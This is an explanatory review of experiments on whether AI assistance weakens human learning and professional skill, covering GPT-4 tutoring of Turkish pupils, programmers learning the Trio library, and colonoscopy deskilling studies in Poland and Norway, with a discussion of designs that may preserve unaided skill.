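*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, describes an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. It appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, and the pupils practised on set problems and then took an exam without notes or laptops. Each exam problem closely matched a practice problem.

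The researchers gave different classes different help during the practice period:

- No AI: pupils had their textbook and notes.
- GPT Base: pupils also had a chat window much like ChatGPT, running the language model GPT-4.
- GPT Tutor: pupils had the same window and model, but with instructions to give hints without giving away the answer. The instructions also contained correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes.

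The table gives scores out of 100. For the two chatbots, it adds the estimated effect to the average score without AI.

| | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The tiny exam difference for GPT Tutor could easily be due to chance.

Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils mostly used GPT Base as a "crutch" and so didn't work through the problems themselves. Another possible explanation for the exam loss is that pupils learned GPT Base's mistakes. Their most common message to it was "What is the answer?", and its answers were right only 51% of the time. But these errors lowered pupils' scores much more in practice than in the exam. The researchers' estimates imply that about two thirds of the exam loss would have remained even if the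 chatbot had made no errors, although that remainder alone could be due to chance.

This is the clearest comparison of two interfaces to one model, but the interfaces differed in more than one way. GPT Tutor withheld answers and also had the correct solutions, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences. GPT Tutor also preserved learning without improving it. Its users scored more than twice as high in practice as pupils with textbooks, but no higher in the exam.

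Other experiments had more encouraging results. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports that, among 274 participants in a mathematics experiment, those who received hints written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, while those who received no help improved by 1.85%. This was a less demanding comparison than the Turkish one, in which the pupils without AI had their textbooks. In *Curriculum-Aligned Conversational AI to Support Pathology Self-Directed Learning in Preclinical Medical Students*, students who prepared with a custom chatbot did better in the group discussions that followed. They also averaged 1.7 on a later two-point retention test, compared with 1.5 after ordinary preparation, but the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

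### Programmers learning a new library

Adults learning at work may behave differently from pupils, since they have chosen the subject and may need it again. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half could use an AI assistant that saw their code and could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

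The programmers with AI scored 4.15 points lower on average. They finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance. All of them completed both tasks, while four of the 26 without AI did not. The gap in scores was widest on questions about debugging, or finding what is wrong with code, which is a skill people need to supervise a coding agent. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI became better at debugging because they ran into more errors and had to fix them.

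The researchers also watched the screen recordings and grouped the AI users by how they worked.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then let it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
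| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

If these differences are real, people can keep most of the learning by spending a few more minutes. But the groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked about concepts may already have been keener to understand the library. Anthropic, where Shen and Tamkin did the work, accepts that the patterns don't show cause and effect. It also notes that participants took the quiz only minutes after the task, so the results may not predict long-term skill. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to do more harm than chat assistants, because users can skip working out what to ask, but they did not test this.

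*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a longer study, follows 10,419 competitive programmers on the practice site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025 and looks for signs in their records that AI was replacing practice. Users with stronger signs generally improved more slowly, except among those who had reached elite contests. Among recent entrants who had reached one, those whose records shifted more towards these signs even performed better without AI. The study suggests that contests that ban AI select people who use it to support their practice. That is plausible, but the records can't show what caused the difference, and programmers who were already improving slowly may have turned to AI more.

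A much-cited experiment by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT measured brain activity instead of skill. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* mentions it as initial evidence that people who write essays with a language model have weaker connections between brain regions. The experiment had 54 participants, only 18 of whom returned for the final session, when they switched between writing with and without the model. Besides the small numbers, the main problem is that people would be expected to show less brain activity when they do less of the writing, even if they hadn't become worse at it.

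### Colonoscopies before and after AI

Evidence that experienced professionals lose skills comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. As part of a trial, the system was automatically switched on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with those from the three months after.

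| | Examinations | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and a clear decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The last two rows show that doctors found adenomas more often with the AI on than with it off, but they found them no more often than before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues therefore suggest that some randomised trials have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because using it on some days had weakened the same doctors' work without it on others. In the terms of the earlier experiments, T can exceed H partly because H has fallen.

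However, the last row also gives reason to doubt that the doctors lost skill. If the AI makes up for what a doctor misses, the detection rate with AI should have been at least as high as before, so something else may have lowered the rate both with and without it. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex don't capture. Busier doctors may also have looked less carefully, and the study has no record of how long they spent on each examination.

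The decline may also matter less for patients than it appears. Doctors found advanced adenomas about as often as before, and found six cancers before the AI was introduced and eight afterwards. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised trials. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling.

A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tracked 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors before the doctors had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often they found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of at least five millimetres.

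| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last. But the result for the experienced doctors is compatible with a final rate anywhere between about 23% (a fall) and about 31% (a rise), so it doesn't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The less experienced group had also had about 17 more months to improve by then, which could have hidden some harm.

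Pedersen and colleagues think both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the effect may wear off once the AI is gone. In that case, the Polish doctors had become less attentive but had not lost the skill. Or the experienced Norwegian doctors, whose results did not improve with the AI, may never have relied on it enough to be affected.

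Trainees may even benefit from working with AI. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who trained with AI later did better on their own than doctors who trained without it. The study was retrospective and covered only six doctors, so individual talent could explain the difference. Still, a trainee has to examine the growth that the AI points out and decide what it is, whereas GPT Base could do a pupil's whole exercise.

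### How a loss can go unnoticed

People are poor judges of their own learning. The Turkish pupils with GPT Base did worse in the exam but did not think they had done worse or learned less. Those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better, but they had not. An employer who asks staff whether AI is weakening their skills may therefore get a sincere but wrong answer.

Company records don't help much either. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that data on how people use AI mainly capture the use of skills they already have. A log may show that a junior programmer completed 40 tasks this month, but not whether the programmer could have completed any of them alone. Experiments can measure this, but only for small groups. The paper concludes that the usual data would be unlikely to reveal whether AI is eroding learning on a large scale, but does not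 claim that this is happening.

### Skills that people can give up

People have always stopped practising skills that machines took over. Most new drivers will never have to use a clutch, and few are worse off for it. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that a doctor who spends less effort scanning each colonoscopy frame for growths can concentrate on exposing the whole bowel lining and deciding which growths matter. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that people need when the AI is missing, impaired or misleading.

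Autor and Manyika similarly argue that letting a skill fade does no harm if the automation never fails, or if its failure doesn't create an emergency that a person has to handle immediately. A driver whose gearbox breaks can stop and call a mechanic, but a pilot has to take over when the autopilot switches off, so pilots must stay in practice for as long as they are the last safeguard. According to Bastani and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration has recommended that pilots use the autopilot as little as possible.

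Losing a skill can cause harm even when there is plenty of time to respond to a failure, because some failures are hard to notice. A broken gearbox is obvious, but when a colonoscopy system overlooks a growth, the doctor sees an ordinary picture, and the patient may learn of the mistake only years later. A skill is therefore safe to give up when people can both detect the machine's failures and recover from them without that skill.

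The result of this test can differ between parts of a job. Shen and Tamkin expect programmers to have less need to remember the exact form of each command, because they can look it up or ask an AI to correct it. They will still need to read code and work out why it fails. But people may learn the second skill by practising the first. The programmers without AI had to fix errors that an assistant could have fixed, and their lead over the group with AI was largest on the debugging questions.

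Not everyone in an organisation needs every skill. A hospital could keep a few doctors who are excellent at unaided colonoscopy and have them check the AI's work. But those doctors will eventually retire, and their replacements will need training. Autor and Manyika worry that AI is taking over the tasks on which research assistants, surgical residents and pilots used to learn. If so, the hospital would have to pay for practice that it no longer needs for its daily work.

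People could also give up the skill of catching errors once another AI catches them more reliably. Claude Code's auto mode already blocks far more dangerous commands than the testers did. The second AI would then replace the person as the last safeguard, which is safe only if the two AIs seldom fail on the same cases. Users would also still need to know what they wanted, which auto mode sometimes misjudged.

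### Designs that preserve skill

Few designs have evidence from a controlled comparison that tested people afterwards without the AI.

| Design | Evidence about unaided skill |
|---|---|
| A tutor that gives hints and has the correct solutions | In a randomised experiment, pupils did as well as those without AI and better than those with a plain chatbot |
| Hints written in advance by ChatGPT | In a controlled experiment, people learned more than they did with no help |
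| Asking the AI for concepts or explanations instead of finished code | Programmers who chose to do this scored higher, but nobody assigned them to do it |
| Learning modes in commercial products, such as ChatGPT's Study Mode | Anthropic recommends considering them but reports no test |
| Regular work or simulation with the AI switched off | Van de Sande and colleagues propose it but report no trial |
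| Separate records of performance with and without AI | Van de Sande and colleagues propose them, and they would reveal a loss without preventing it |

Forced reflection reduced overreliance in the meal experiment and might also preserve skill, but that experiment did not test people afterwards without the AI. The successful designs all come from teaching, where learning is the purpose and a slower answer does little harm. An employer who wants the work finished today has less reason to choose a tool that withholds the answer.

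Switching the AI off is the most obvious remedy for professionals, but people don't always comply when told to work without it. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did in the second, after a stricter warning. The Polish centres avoided this problem because their system switched itself off. Their doctors worked without AI in nearly half of their examinations, yet their unaided detection rate still fell. If the AI caused that fall, frequent unaided work was not enough to prevent it. The doctors may also have needed feedback, such as seeing what the AI would have marked after each unaided examination. A hospital could test this by giving such feedback to half of its doctors.
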